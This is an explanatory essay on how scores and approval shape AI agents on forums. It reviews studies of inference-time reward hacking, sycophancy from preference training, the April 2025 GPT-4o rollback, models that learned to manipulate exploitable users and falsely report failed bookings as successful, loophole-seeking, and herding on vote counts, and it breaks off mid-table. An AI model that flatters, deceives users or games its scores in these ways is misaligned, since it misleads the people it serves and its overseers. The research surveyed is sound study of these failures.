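Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, can do harm even if the agent never sees a score. Wren's program could have Wren draft ten posts, ask another model to predict the votes for each, and publish the one with the highest prediction. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the danger to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest of many bids usually exceeds what the item is worth. As the number of drafts grows, it becomes more likely that the winning draft was chosen because of an error in its score.

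The winner's curse does not by itself make selection harmful. Suppose each score is the draft's quality plus bell-shaped random noise. The winning score will tend to overstate the winner's quality, but the winner still has the highest expected quality, and drawing more drafts still improves the average post. Quality falls only if whatever inflates the score also lowers quality, or if the score is most misleading among the outputs it rates highest.

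A small model shows how this works. Give each draft a quality q and an amount of bait b, such as a headline more dramatic than the facts. Let q and b be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Readers respond to both, so the score is

s = q + b,

while the true value of the post is

v = q − b²/2.

A little bait costs almost nothing, but the cost grows with its square. (A negative b is a headline duller than the facts, which also makes the post less useful.)

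Now suppose that only the score is known. Because q and b vary equally, each accounts for half the score on average, so both have an expected value of s/2. Each also has a remaining variance of 1/2. The expected square of a quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so the expected value of b² is s²/4 + 1/2. Substituting these into the formula for v gives

E[v | s] = s/2 − ½(s²/4 + ½) = s/2 − s²/8 − 1/4.

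The slope of this curve is 1/2 − s/4, so a post's average value rises with its score s up to s = 2 and falls beyond that. A post with a score of 4 has an average value of −1/4, the same as a post with a score of 0.

Best-of-n moves along this curve because the winning score rises with the number of drafts. These are the averages for the winning draft:

| Number of drafts | Score s | Quality q | True value v |
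|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.62 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten drafts gives the best result. With more than ten, the winner's score and quality keep rising, but the damage from bait grows faster. With a thousand, the winner is worth less than a draft chosen at random, even though the scores have risen throughout.

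The turning point depends on how much the bait, b, varies. If the standard deviation of b is 2 instead of 1, quality accounts for a fifth of the score, and the expected value peaks at a score of about 0.31, barely above average. Wahi constructs a worse case, in which the score overrates a poor output that the model already produces half the time. Selection then lowers quality from the second draft onwards.

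An agent that revises its posts can also do worse than one that selects among them. In the example, selection finds drafts with more quality as well as more bait. A reviser can add bait to a finished post without changing its quality, which is often easier than finding something more useful to say. If the headline was accurate to begin with, every such edit raises the score and lowers the post's true value.

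### Limiting the selection

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the average true value changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger in best-of-n and some related methods. This allows four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which is misleading because steady improvement is one of the possibilities. The theorem is useful in practice because, when the true value rises and then falls, there is only one peak to find.

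Their algorithm for finding it is called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of outputs with both their ordinary scores and trustworthy ratings of their true value. HedgeTune first converts each score into a percentile u between 0 and 1. The percentile of the best of n outputs has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. If r(u) is the average true value of outputs at percentile u, the average true value of the winner is

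∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

At the peak, a small change in n makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to n is zero:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number. For the posts with bait, the answer is ten.

A gentler method, soft best-of-n, chooses among the n outputs at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λs), where s is an output's score, so higher-scoring outputs are more likely to be chosen. HedgeTune can set λ, which controls how strongly the score counts. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the score misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more outputs to choose from, tuned soft selection achieved a true value about 10% higher than best-of-n. If the score always conflicts with the true value, the best setting is λ = 0, which ignores the score.

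Trustworthy ratings are hard to get. Khalaf and colleagues propose a stronger AI judge as one source, but someone needs to check such a judge on cases that were not used to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a production system in which an AI judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories. For Wren, somebody would have to rate a sample of drafts for usefulness, and do it again whenever the forum's audience or Wren's writing style changed.

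Another remedy is to repair the scoring rule. The models in *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) exploited flaws in written rubrics in 50% to 70% of cases. When they could criticise their own answers and rewrite the rubric, they typically removed the flaw more than 90% of the time. This works because a rubric's criteria are written down, which is not true of forum votes. HedgeTune does not need written criteria, but it only controls how strongly a program selects among drafts. If Wren reads its votes and puts more bait into every draft, even a well-tuned selector can only choose a post with bait in it.

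## Sycophancy, and what training on approval does

If training on approval has given Wren a habit of pleasing its readers, it may write this way on a forum before anyone has voted on its posts. Its behaviour there depends on how strong the habit is and which cues in the context trigger it.

### From preferences to a habit

The best-known early account of this habit is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of free-form writing task, then examined existing data on human preferences. A response was more likely to win a comparison if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a convincing sycophantic answer above a correct one, and optimizing outputs against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human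 preferences were probably part of the cause.

Training on human preferences is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), most evidence that RLHF strengthens sycophancy is observational, and it often does not show whether the cause is the learned reward, the training algorithm, or a combination of the two.

Sycophancy is hard to measure because agreement is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They graded responses from three sets of human preference data. In all three, the preferred response and its rival were most often equally agreeable. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred response was more agreeable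 in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries.

The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, but not always. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that people reward flattery and models learn to flatter.

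Still, a weak preference can produce a strong habit, because training can exaggerate it. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, π₀(y) the starting model's probability of giving response y, and r(y) the reward, the best possible model under this scheme gives y a probability of

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Soft best-of-n uses this weighting, with λ = 1/β. The usual reward model sets the difference between two rewards equal to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other. So if people prefer the agreeing response with odds of k to 1, training multiplies the language model's odds of agreeing by k^(1/β).

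In HH-RLHF, leaving out ties, k is 35.5/24.9, or about 1.43. If a model initially agrees with 10% of users' claims, training on this mild preference raises that to 14% when the penalty strength β is 1, 40% when β is 0.2, and 79% when β is 0.1.

This calculation assumes that people preferred those responses because they were agreeable. Many of them were probably better because the user was right, and an ideal learner would agree only with users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model might instead learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

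The approval can also come from an AI judge. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics rewarded it anyway. The one for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each rubric and on its opposite.

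After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite values and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. But the researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to have this effect, and rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment shows one way sycophancy can enter training, but not how often this happens.

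### Cues that set it off

A short piece of text can change how sycophantic a model is after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

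The profile had less influence when it was further from the message. With 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated science, mathematics and coding questions between them, the profile added 3.9 points. After an equally long conversation with the same user, it added 1.8 points, perhaps because the conversation had already revealed much of what the profile contained.

Even without a profile, the tone of the message mattered. The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it. A much smaller cue can also change a model's answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten models reversed 46% of their answers on classification tasks when asked only "are you sure?"

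These effects occur without any change to the weights, and Wren's notes could affect it in a similar way. A line saying that its readers like confessions is a profile of an audience. If distance matters here too, the line will influence Wren most when it comes just before the instruction to write. OpenClaw loads its instruction files at the start of the context, so a line in those files might have less effect late in a long session.

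However, none of these comparisons shows that training on approval made the models sensitive to the cues. A model also learns from ordinary text, in which people often write to suit their readers, and it might respond to a profile for that reason alone. To find out, researchers would need to give the same cues to a model before and after preference training.

### Giving way over 25 turns

Wren's readers can also argue with it for days in the comments. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a test with 500 conversations of five turns each. It measures how soon a model abandons its position under scripted pressure and how often it changes sides.

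*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the script with a language model playing a stubborn, mistaken user. The simulated user read each reply and chose from 24 tactics, such as appealing to emotion or claiming that everybody knows the answer. It argued for up to 25 turns and never accepted a correction. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, recorded a collapse when the tested model asserted the user's false belief as a general truth. Half of the 200 conversations began with a question that assumed something untrue, and half with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype.

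| Model | False belief: first answer wrong | False belief: collapsed by turn 5 | False belief: collapsed by turn 25 | Stereotype: collapsed by turn 5 | Stereotype: collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

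Tang and colleagues' collapse rates include first answers that failed to state the correct position, although a model can't abandon a position it never held. Leaving out these answers changes the 25-turn rates by about one point at most. The judge is a more serious concern, since it was also one of the tested models. A person who labelled 100 turns without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 88 of them.

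A test with only five turns would have missed many of these collapses. The simulated user was also more effective because it could adapt. By turn 5, DeepSeek had collapsed on 50% of the false beliefs under its pressure, compared with 20% under the fixed script from SYCON Bench. Emotional appeals weakened a model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 21.6% for plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and may have used emotional appeals when a model was already wavering.

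In many collapses, the model's written reasoning still contained the correct position. This happened in 76 of DeepSeek's 92 collapses on false beliefs and in 26 of the 52 Claude Sonnet 5 collapses that had any written reasoning. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek first said that they detect metal, but agreed with the user at turn 12. Its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

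Tang and colleagues infer that such a model is choosing to please the user. The reasoning rules out simple ignorance in these cases, but a model might also give in because it has started to follow the user's lead, or because it takes 24 objections as evidence.

The user in this test is always wrong, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. *FIGS* (2026) makes the same criticism of SYCON Bench, which rewards holding firm and never gives the model a good reason to reconsider. An agent on a forum needs to be able to hold firm and to reconsider. Wren should correct its bug report if a reader points out a real error, but not if 25 readers repeat a false objection.

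Tang and colleagues also tested versions of a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, from before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On stereotypes, the trained versions collapsed at rates of 44% and 62%, compared with 8% for the raw model. But the raw model often repeated one fixed reply, which counted as holding firm, so the gap is not clear evidence against the training.

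### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with an updated version. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday the 25th, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day.

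OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful in general, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

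The ratings may not have been the only cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. It also said that a user's stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Nobody outside the company can separate these causes, because OpenAI did not publish results for versions of the update with one change removed.

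Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, and both gave good results. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and released the update based on the trial's results. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The trial therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would be likely to pass. A forum that tested a new version of Wren by counting its upvotes would have the same problem.

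Of OpenAI's two remedies, restoring the old model changed the weights, and the new system prompt changed only the context. OpenAI reported that the new prompt removed much of the harm while the faulty weights were still in use. Instructions can therefore weaken a disposition left by training, just as other text in the context can trigger it.

### Learning which users to manipulate

In the GPT-4o case, the sycophancy was obvious within days because it affected so many users. A model can also learn to be sycophantic only towards the few users who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. They collected conversations, kept the ones with the best and worst ratings, and adjusted the weights to make the well-rated responses more likely and the badly rated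 ones less likely. They then repeated the process with the new model.

The model had already been through safety training and began with almost no harmful behaviour, apart from some bad advice. Within a few rounds it learned to do whatever earned good ratings. It encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs, and it agreed with political opinions, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, it told users their booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and gave bad ratings when told about it. It also learned to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something dangerous, because the simulated users who went ahead were happier and gave higher ratings afterwards.

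The first version of the experiment made every user exploitable, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. In a second version, only 2% of users in those conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model's context included notes from earlier conversations, which it could use to infer what sort of user it was talking to. It learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else sensible advice. Treating the two groups differently earned the highest ratings, because most users penalised the harmful replies that the 2% rewarded.

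Williams and colleagues illustrated the result by running the same model weights on two contexts that differed only in the notes about the user. In both, a man named Mateo writes that he has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, and wants to control his anger. When the notes suggested that Mateo was independent-minded, the model praised his honesty and offered to help him find the causes. When they suggested he was gullible, it blamed his staff and his wife and told him to assert his dominance.

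Ordinary safety tests would probably miss such a model. After training in which 2% of users were exploitable, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved some test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in one, where the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging users from booking.

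Some models in this study also wrote private reasoning before they answered. After training, they mostly used it to justify whatever the ratings rewarded. Written reasoning may therefore not reveal why a model gave in, which is another reason to be careful with Tang's finding.

The study's main weakness is its simulated users. The researchers told them how to react, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings but not how common those ratings are. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users would be enough, and the second version of their experiment supports this. The model was also small. Larger models with better safety training might resist for longer, or might recognise the exploitable users sooner.

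Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer, whereas a forum agent can read its audience's earlier comments. If training has already taught the agent to treat receptive people differently, those comments may give it enough information to do so.

### Competing for an audience

Chatbot users rate the answers to their own questions, whereas posts on a social network compete with each other for the same readers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of training on the results of such competition. They had the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 each write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

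For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini then played an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the version that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. This is best-of-n selection with n = 2, except that training on the winners changes the model's weights. The second method, text feedback, did the same but also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

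El and Zou then tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates and stories. The trained models usually beat the originals, though by small margins. The largest gain was for Qwen's social media posts after text feedback, which won 57.5% of comparisons, where equal quality would give 50%. GPT-4o checked all the texts for five kinds of undesirable content, and the table gives the percentage of texts containing each.

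| Content | Qwen: original | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: original | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
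| Encouragement of harm in social media posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The paper's headline figures look much more dramatic than these rates because they are relative increases from low rates. The reported 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training, even though its posts also became more popular. The reported 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches. The paper's summary pairs that rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the sales gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception came from text feedback.

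Some of the changes may be chance. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts. Before training, Qwen's rate of social media disinformation was 1.66% in one version of the experiment and 2.70% in the other. A difference of a percentage point can apparently arise without training, and all the changes in the table for false sales claims and encouragement of harm are smaller than that. With the second audience, text feedback again raised Qwen's disinformation rate, to 4.79%, but rejection fine-tuning lowered it slightly. Populism rose in every case with both audiences, which makes it the most reliable result, although people can reasonably disagree about whether it counts as harm.

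The disinformation was often minor. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, and Qwen or Llama, after text feedback, wrote that there were 80. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Inventions like these make a text more vivid, and the simulated readers could not check them. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can look things up, might reduce the problem by punishing fabrication.

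The researchers also showed people pairs of sales pitches, one by the original Llama and one by Llama after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it received from the simulated audience. So the increase in appeal carried over to real people, at least for sales. The check did not test whether training on people's approval would have taught the models to deceive, because all the training votes came from GPT-4o mini.

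Llama's result suggests that popularity need not favour falsehood. The two models began with very different rates of disinformation and ended with similar ones. Training may have pulled both towards the taste of the same audience, though two models are too few to be sure. An agent that already exaggerates more than its readers like could become more accurate by following their votes.

### Training compared with prompting

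El and Zou's models changed because each round of approval altered their weights. Wren can only read its votes, so the results matter less for Wren if reading votes changes behaviour much less than training does. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares training with methods that leave the weights unchanged. Its benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated settings with written rules and a scoring system, based on subjects such as airline tickets, drug patents and social media.

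In each setting, Qwen3 30B proposed plans for earning a high score. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, worked out what would happen and counted the points. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the program wrote a rule to close it and added that rule to the prompt. One method trained Qwen3 with reinforcement learning. The other, iterative prompting, gave it the same kind of growing list of rules but left its weights unchanged. Each method could try 60 plans per setting.

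In the social media setting, iterative prompting reached a top score of 720, and reinforcement learning scored about 25 times that, or roughly 18,000. Plans earn one point per thousand views with no upper limit, so a single plan that the simulator predicts will go viral can make the ratio very large. If all the points came from views, the two scores would mean 720,000 and 18 million views.

A less volatile measure is the share of known loopholes each method found. Liu and colleagues took 32 settings from real regulations whose loopholes authorities later closed. The "synthetic" settings contained planted loopholes, and the "fictional" ones moved them to invented worlds.

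| Method | Real regulations | Synthetic rules | Fictional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Best-of-n | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Iterative prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |

Training had a clear advantage on real regulations, but much less than a factor of 25. Evolutionary search did as well as training on synthetic rules, and both it and best-of-n did better than training on fictional rules. Evolutionary search also doesn't change the model's weights. It favours high-scoring plans, has the model combine and alter them, and keeps the best results. A program that showed Wren its two most popular posts and prompted it to combine them would work similarly.

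Iterative prompting is a poor substitute for an agent that reads its own votes. Liu and colleagues describe a prompt that listed the forbidden loopholes, but not one that included the model's earlier plans and their scores. Song's method supplied that record and considerably improved results on several tasks. The factor of 25 therefore compares training with prompting that lacked the most relevant information. A fair comparison would give the untrained model the same 60 attempts and its full history of plans and scores.

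SocioHack also offers evidence that training can instil a general habit of looking for loopholes. Liu and colleagues trained the model only on the real regulations, then tested it on the synthetic and fictional rules. The best versions found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes than models trained directly on those rules, but the researchers chose these versions after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in their favour. Williams and colleagues likewise found that harmful behaviour often spread from one kind of conversation to others. An agent could therefore start exploiting a forum's voting rules without having trained on a forum.

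### What training results imply for fixed weights

Training experiments show which behaviour an audience rewards. If simulated readers prefer vivid but false details, an agent that learns from those readers is rewarded for supplying them, whether it learns through its weights or its context. But the experiments cannot establish that an agent with fixed weights would discover the same behaviour, because training uses far more feedback. For each task, El and Zou's models learned from 20,480 verdicts, 20 on each of 1,024 items, while Wren's three posts had 45 upvotes in total. Training also makes a small, lasting change to the weights after each batch of examples, whereas an agent with fixed weights has to work out any lesson again from whatever its program has put in the context.

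An agent that has been through such training doesn't need to discover what earns approval. Williams and colleagues' model gave Mateo two opposite answers with the same weights, and a few lines of notes were enough to determine which one he got. A sign of approval in Wren's context might similarly trigger a habit it already has. Wren could then change its behaviour after one popular post, much faster than it could learn from the votes themselves.

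To separate the habit from the response to votes, a researcher could take two versions of a model, one trained on approval and one not, and run each with its scores visible and with its scores hidden. Let S be some measure of sycophancy in its posts. The response to visible scores is

S(visible) − S(hidden)

for each version. If training has left only a general habit of pleasing people, the trained version will be more sycophantic in both conditions, and this difference will be the same for the two versions. A larger difference in the trained version would mean that training had also made it more responsive to votes.

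The experiments so far cover only parts of this design. Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept the weights fixed and varied the context, but they used user profiles rather than scores. El and Zou varied the weights, but their models saw no scores when they wrote the test posts. Sycophancy towards a person is also an imperfect guide to how an agent responds to a score. A user who objects provides words, feelings and sometimes arguments that a downvote lacks, so a model that gives in after repeated argument might still ignore a negative score.

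## Popularity counts and ranked lists as cues

An agent that has never received a vote can still be influenced by votes on other agents' posts. Suppose an agent is looking for a backup tool to recommend to its owner, and a forum shows 300 upvotes for one tool and 4 for another. The agent may read about the popular tool first, and may also judge it more favourably.

Following a vote count is often sensible, because 300 readers may know something that Wren does not. It becomes herding when Wren follows their choice instead of using its own judgement. If most of those readers were also following the count, the 300 votes contain much less information than they seem to, and may trace back to a few early voters who happened to like that tool. Economists call this chain of imitation an information cascade.

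Researchers cannot tell from a live forum how much of a post's success is luck, because they see its history only once. The standard experiment on this question therefore runs the process several times from the same starting point.

### The Music Lab

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a site for teenagers. Participants picked a song from a menu, rated it while it played, and could then download it.

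A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads measured each song's appeal without social influence. The website randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero. If a song's success then differed between worlds by more than chance would explain, the cause had to be the participants' influence on one another.

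The researchers ran the experiment twice. One version arranged the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. The other listed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both versions, visible counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. They also made success harder to predict, since different songs did well in different worlds. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. The most appealing songs still seldom failed and the least appealing seldom became hits, but a song of middling appeal could reach almost any level of popularity.

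### The same experiment with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment with 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent was one run of a model, with an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. The researchers generated 48 new songs, which no model could have been trained on, and gave the agents titles and lyrics instead of audio.

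An agent first saw all 48 song titles and chose four. It then read the lyrics of those four, the only songs it could recommend, and answered yes or no to recommending each one. Every yes raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn. The counts appeared at both steps, so they could affect which lyrics an agent read as well as whether it recommended them.

Each model had 17 worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order without counts. In the eight worlds that Hashemi and colleagues call weak influence, 720 agents per world saw the counts, but the order was still random. In the eight strong-influence worlds, also of 720 agents each, the prompt showed the counts, listed the titles by count and told the agents so. No world ranked the songs without showing the counts, so the experiment did not test how agents respond to rank alone.

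### Divergence, unpredictability and self-correction

All three of the study's main measures use a song's market share, which is its fraction of all the recommendations in its world. If p(i) is the share of song i in a world with counts and q(i) its share in the independent world, the divergence of that world is

D = Σ p(i) · log[p(i)/q(i)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when all the shares match. With two songs, an even split that became 80 to 20 under influence would give 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4, or about 0.19. The researchers added half a recommendation to every song in both worlds because a song with an independent share of zero could otherwise make the divergence infinite.

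Divergence compares each world with independent choice, while unpredictability compares the eight worlds with one another. A song's unpredictability is the average difference in its market share over all 28 pairs of worlds, and the overall figure is the average over the 48 songs. The maximum is 2/48, or about 4.2 percentage points, which occurs when no two worlds recommend any of the same songs.

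To measure self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and correlated the songs' ranking in each half with their ranking in the independent world. If the correlation is higher in the later half, popularity has moved towards the songs agents would have chosen on their own.

The independent choices are a baseline but do not measure quality, because each agent chose its four songs from their titles. A good song with a dull title would score badly even without social influence. A high divergence therefore shows that the counts changed what the agents recommended, but not that the recommendations got worse.

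### How closely the models followed the counts

Popularity counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, whereas Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

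These ratios probably exaggerate the difference between models and people. Divergence rises steeply when a song with a tiny independent share becomes a hit, and the models had more songs with tiny shares because their independent choices were more concentrated than people's. The gap was smaller for unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between worlds, which does not have this problem. Under strong influence, unpredictability was 2.9 percentage points for models that answer without reasoning first, more than twice the human figure. It averaged about 1.5 points for the five reasoning models, slightly above the human figure, though three of the five were slightly below it.

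When the researchers randomly split an independent population that saw no counts into two halves, the same measure was about 0.3 points. The models' tastes were stable, so nearly all the variation between worlds came from the counts.

The choices of the first 30 agents also predicted what later agents recommended. The table gives correlations between a song's final share and its share in the independent world, and between its share among the first 30 agents and its share among later agents.

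| Population | Independent world, weak influence | Independent world, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | >0.99 |

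Under strong influence, Gemma 3 4B reproduced the ranking its first 30 agents happened to produce, almost regardless of its independent preferences. GPT-5's high correlation with its first 30 agents is less worrying because its final shares also stayed close to its independent choices. Those 30 agents presumably had much the same preferences as the rest.

The low human figure of 0.32 is partly due to noise. People in that version downloaded about 1.2 songs each, so the first 30 people made only about 35 downloads among 48 songs, which is too few for a reliable prediction. By comparison, 30 agents that each read four sets of lyrics could make up to 120 recommendations.

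People corrected their early mistakes more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with counts, later downloads matched independent taste better than earlier ones. The average correlation between downloads and independent taste rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the grid worlds and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the ranked-list worlds. Some model worlds moved towards independent taste and others away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. A change of zero can mean a world is stuck on poor choices or had little to correct, as may be true of GPT-5.

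Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results as a rough benchmark because the two experiments differed in more than their participants. People listened to songs and downloaded them, while agents read lyrics and recommended songs. People also chose how many songs to listen to, while agents always read the lyrics of four. Four is close to the human average, but the median person listened to only one. Nobody has yet run the agents' version of the experiment with people, which would show how much these differences matter.

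People favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, whereas most of the models chose almost evenly from all positions. Some of the human response to the ranked list was therefore a response to position, so the models' sensitivity to popularity may exceed people's by more than the figures show. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, which could not talk to one another. A forum where many different models argue might correct itself better or worse than these populations.

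### How fast an early error fades

The strength of imitation determines whether 720 choices are enough to correct an unlucky start. Consider readers who choose between two posts, A and B. Let a be the proportion who would choose A on their own, and x the proportion who have chosen it so far. Suppose the next reader gives weight λ to popularity and weight 1 − λ to the posts' own appeal, and so chooses A with probability

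λx + (1 − λ)a.

If n readers have already chosen, the next choice changes x by an average of

(1 − λ)(a − x)/(n + 1).

On average, each reader therefore multiplies the error, x − a, by 1 − (1 − λ)/(n + 1). Over many readers, the product of these factors makes the error roughly proportional to n^−(1−λ).

Suppose A's share is 20 percentage points too high after 30 choices. By choice 720, the number of choices has grown 24-fold, so the remaining error is 20 × 24^−(1−λ) percentage points.

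| Weight on popularity, λ | Error after 720 choices | Choices needed to reach 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 points | 150 |
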